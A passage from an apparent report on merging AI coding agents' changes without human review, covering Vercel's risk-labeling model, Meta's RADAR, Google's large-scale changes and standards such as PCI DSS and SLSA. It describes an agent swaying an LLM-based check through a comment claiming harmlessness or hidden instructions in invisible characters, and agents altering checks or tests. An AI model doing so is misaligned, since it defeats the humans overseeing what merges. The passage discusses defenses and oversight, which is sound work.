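Liang and colleagues treat the validity of a test and the independence of the evaluation as separate properties. A merge rule needs both. The team can protect the whole check the way it protects snapshots, by keeping the check, recorded outputs and merge rule in a separate repository that the agent can't write to, and running the check on a machine the agent doesn't control. A person should read any proposed edit to these files.

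An agent can also influence a check that uses a language model, for instance by writing a code comment that claims the change is harmless. In *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, the web-hosting company Vercel describes some defenses for a model that decides which pull requests can skip review. The system strips out invisible characters that could carry hidden instructions. The model can answer only "high risk" or "low risk", and a person reviews the change if the model fails or gives an invalid answer. Vercel acknowledges that no single defense is completely reliable.

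### Releasing in stages and undoing changes

A staged release limits the damage when a faulty change passes the automated checks. The team might give the new version to 1% of customers, compare its error rate with the old version's, and then widen the release, keeping the old version ready in case it needs to switch back. This works well for crashes and slowdowns, but it would probably not reveal a one-cent rounding error in a tax calculation, because the program would report no failure and few customers check the rounding.

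Undoing a change gets harder as later changes build on it. The merge rule should therefore state in advance what would make the team stop merging unread changes. Before its trial began, Vercel decided to end the trial if engineers undid more than 5.1% of changes (three times the usual rate), if the team had to roll back more than 7.2 deployments a week, or if engineers turned against the system.

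Vercel also introduced the system gradually. At first, the model labeled pull requests without affecting them, and the team spent about three weeks improving its instructions. The system then showed engineers its reasons so that they could object. Low-risk changes merged without review only in the last phase.

### Google: approving a pattern once

Google stopped having people read every copy of a repetitive edit long before coding agents existed. Wright's *Large-Scale Changes* describes how Google replaces an outdated function in thousands of places. The person making the change first submits a plan to a committee of about a dozen people. A tool called Rosie then splits the edits into small changes, runs every test that depends on the edited files, and sends each change to a reviewer.

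The engineers who owned the affected code often gave these changes only a cursory look. Most of the changes therefore go to a "global approver" who knows what the edits should look like. The approver uses tools that automatically approve any change matching the expected pattern, and reads only the exceptions. Google merges thousands of changes a day this way.

In effect, a person approves the pattern instead of each edit. This works because a conventional program makes the same edit everywhere. An agent may handle each file differently, so ten good edits are weaker evidence that the eleventh is good.

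Chromium's *Chrome Large Scale Changes* describes a similar process. A second person must still approve every change, but can approve the whole set with one command after spot-checking it.

According to Exponent's *Google's AI-Assisted Coding Interview (2026 Guide)* (2026), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it. This doesn't show how closely the engineers read the code.

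### Meta: risk scores and track records

Meta lets some changes merge without human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that combines fixed rules, a risk score and an AI reviewer. The score comes from a model that predicts how likely a diff is to cause harm, mainly a production incident. Becker and colleagues use a similar score to choose which diffs get just-in-time tests.

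The requirements depend on where the diff came from. If a conventional program makes a fixed edit, people can approve the program once, and its diffs then skip AI review. RACER, Meta's AI tool for routine code changes, has to meet stricter conditions. It works from stored instructions called runbooks, each for one type of task, such as removing unused code. To merge diffs unread, a runbook must meet these conditions:

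- Over the past 60 days, its diffs caused no production incidents and led to few reverts or human rejections. It must also have merged enough diffs for that record to mean something.
- The new diff ranks among the safest 20% by risk score, or the safest 50% if the runbook is on an approved list.
- The AI reviewer classifies every edit as safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.
- The runbook stays within a daily limit, which ranges from 10 to 2,000 diffs.

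An approved diff then waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it. RADAR excludes code subject to SOX, a US financial-reporting law. It also blocks runbooks with "test" in their names, so agents don't alter test infrastructure without human oversight. Vercel classifies changes to tests as low risk, but RADAR's rule is safer for a team that relies on its tests to decide what merges.

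RADAR has reviewed 535,290 diffs and merged 331,720. The diffs it reviewed had one-third the revert rate and one-fiftieth the production incident rate of other diffs. But RADAR selects diffs because they look safe, so they should cause less trouble whether or not anyone reads them. The rates also cover all the diffs it reviewed, including about 200,000 that it did not merge itself.

Meta relaxed the risk threshold from the safest 25% of diffs to the safest 50%, and Adams and colleagues report that safety did not get worse. They don't give separate incident rates for before and after the change, so readers can't check how much it affected safety.

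### Vercel and StrongDM: merging agent code unread

Vercel's trial covered a repository with more than 400 pull requests a week. Changes to payments, security, infrastructure or data integrity count as high risk and need a human reviewer. Pull requests that change 100 or more files or touch protected folders also count as high risk. Refactorings, documentation and visual styling count as low risk.

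During the trial, engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk pull requests that merged without review and two of the 513 that people reviewed. Vercel concludes that skipping review made no measurable difference. However, engineers could ask for a review whenever they wanted one, so the two groups of pull requests may have differed in difficulty. Revert counts also leave out faults that nobody noticed or that engineers repaired without undoing the change.

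The model wrongly labeled 8% of security changes and 7% of data-integrity changes as low risk. The rule about protected folders may have sent some of those to a person anyway.

Vercel and Meta both rely heavily on a model that reads the change, and neither describes running the old and new versions side by side. Their results suggest that a company can merge many low-risk changes without a human reading them and see no obvious rise in serious problems, but they don't test a merge rule based on comparing behavior. The Bun port used tests as its main standard, and its team later found at least 19 regressions.

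StrongDM, the security company that forbids human review, goes furthest. It also forbids people to write code, according to *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026). People supply specifications and scenarios, and agents write the code and test it until it meets them. McCarthy suggests that a team spend at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models, but that figure measures effort and doesn't measure how many faults get through.

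### Which standards require a human approver

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) requires companies that handle payment cards to review their own software for vulnerabilities before release. The review can be manual, automated or both. If it is manual, someone other than the code's author must do it, and management must approve the result.

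A behavior comparison would not meet the review requirement on its own, because a vulnerability carried over from the old code would pass. The standard's guidance also recommends checking that sensitive data does not get into logs, and a comparison of tax amounts would miss such a leak. The standard also prohibits replaying traffic with real card numbers in a test environment unless that environment has the same protections as the company's other systems for card data.

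Under PCI DSS, companies must also document the approval of production changes by "authorized parties", according to the text in WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.1*. The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles*, which is guidance rather than a set of requirements, advises against letting AI give management-level approval, because AI cannot accept responsibility. It also advises against fully automating the process from writing software to deploying it. It does allow a responsible person to give specific or blanket approval, for example for an AI system that installs security updates. A signed merge rule might count as blanket approval for low-risk refactorings, but the company should settle this with its assessor first.

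SLSA, a voluntary framework for protecting software from tampering, requires review only at Level 4, its highest level for source code. At that level, SLSA's *Source* requires two "trusted persons" to agree to every change on a protected branch, and it defines a trusted person as a human. If a developer submits an agent's change, a second person must review it. If the agent submits the change, two people must review it.

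SLSA allows an exception for a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates libraries. The robot must work in an explicitly defined context, and no single person can have influence over its identity or code. A general coding agent fits this description poorly if one developer's instructions can determine what it submits. A team could apply the same requirement to its merge check, so that no single developer can alter the check.

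SOC 2 is an audit framework for companies that handle customers' data. Vercel argues that such frameworks require a consistent, documented process for changes, but not necessarily a human reader for each one, and reports that it remained compliant. It also says the model now records a reason for every decision, whereas 52% of approvals under mandatory review had no documentation.

### The case for and against routine reading

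Reviewers' behavior is the strongest evidence that routine reading adds little. At Vercel, they approved more than half of pull requests without a comment and 18% in under five minutes. The only rollback involving an incident during the trial came from a change that the model had labeled high risk and a person had then approved. Salesforce's *Scaling Code Reviews* describes the same tendency in reviewers to approve code they don't fully understand when careful review seems to take more effort than it is worth.

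Requiring fewer reviews may also improve the ones that remain. After Vercel stopped requiring approval for low-risk changes, the wait for a first review of large, high-risk changes fell from 24.7 hours to 9 hours. The share of high-risk reviews that raised security concerns rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. Reviewers may have read more closely, though the mix of changes may also have shifted.

A review can be useful even if it ends in approval without comments. The reviewer may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, or learned something needed for a later repair. After reviews became optional, 43% of Vercel's low-risk pull requests still got one, and Vercel says some teams value this for sharing knowledge.

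Code can also become harder to change while its behavior stays correct. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026) describes an internal dashboard that a developer rebuilt with AI agents, at first without an AI review of the code's structure. When the developer later ran that review, it found three nearly identical pieces of code for handling requests. Before then, a change to how users choose dates had required edits to more than 40 files. Comparing outputs would not have revealed either problem. The developer concluded that, without human review or the extra AI reviews, the agent was steadily making the code harder to maintain.

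Adams and colleagues recognize a similar trade-off between faster review and the spread of knowledge among engineers. They consider it favorable for now, because the diffs RADAR handles differ from the ones people usually review, but they warn that this may change as automation expands.

Accountability is a separate concern. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that practices like StrongDM's upend the usual way of assigning responsibility for software, and that existing regulation isn't ready for them. A team can partly address this by naming a person who answers for every change merged under the rule and has the authority to suspend the rule, though that person may not understand the code well enough to repair it.

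The team can have people read some routine changes even when a check would pass them, chosen so that at least two people stay familiar with each important part of the program. The team still needs a separate random audit, because changes chosen for learning would give a biased estimate of how many faults get through.
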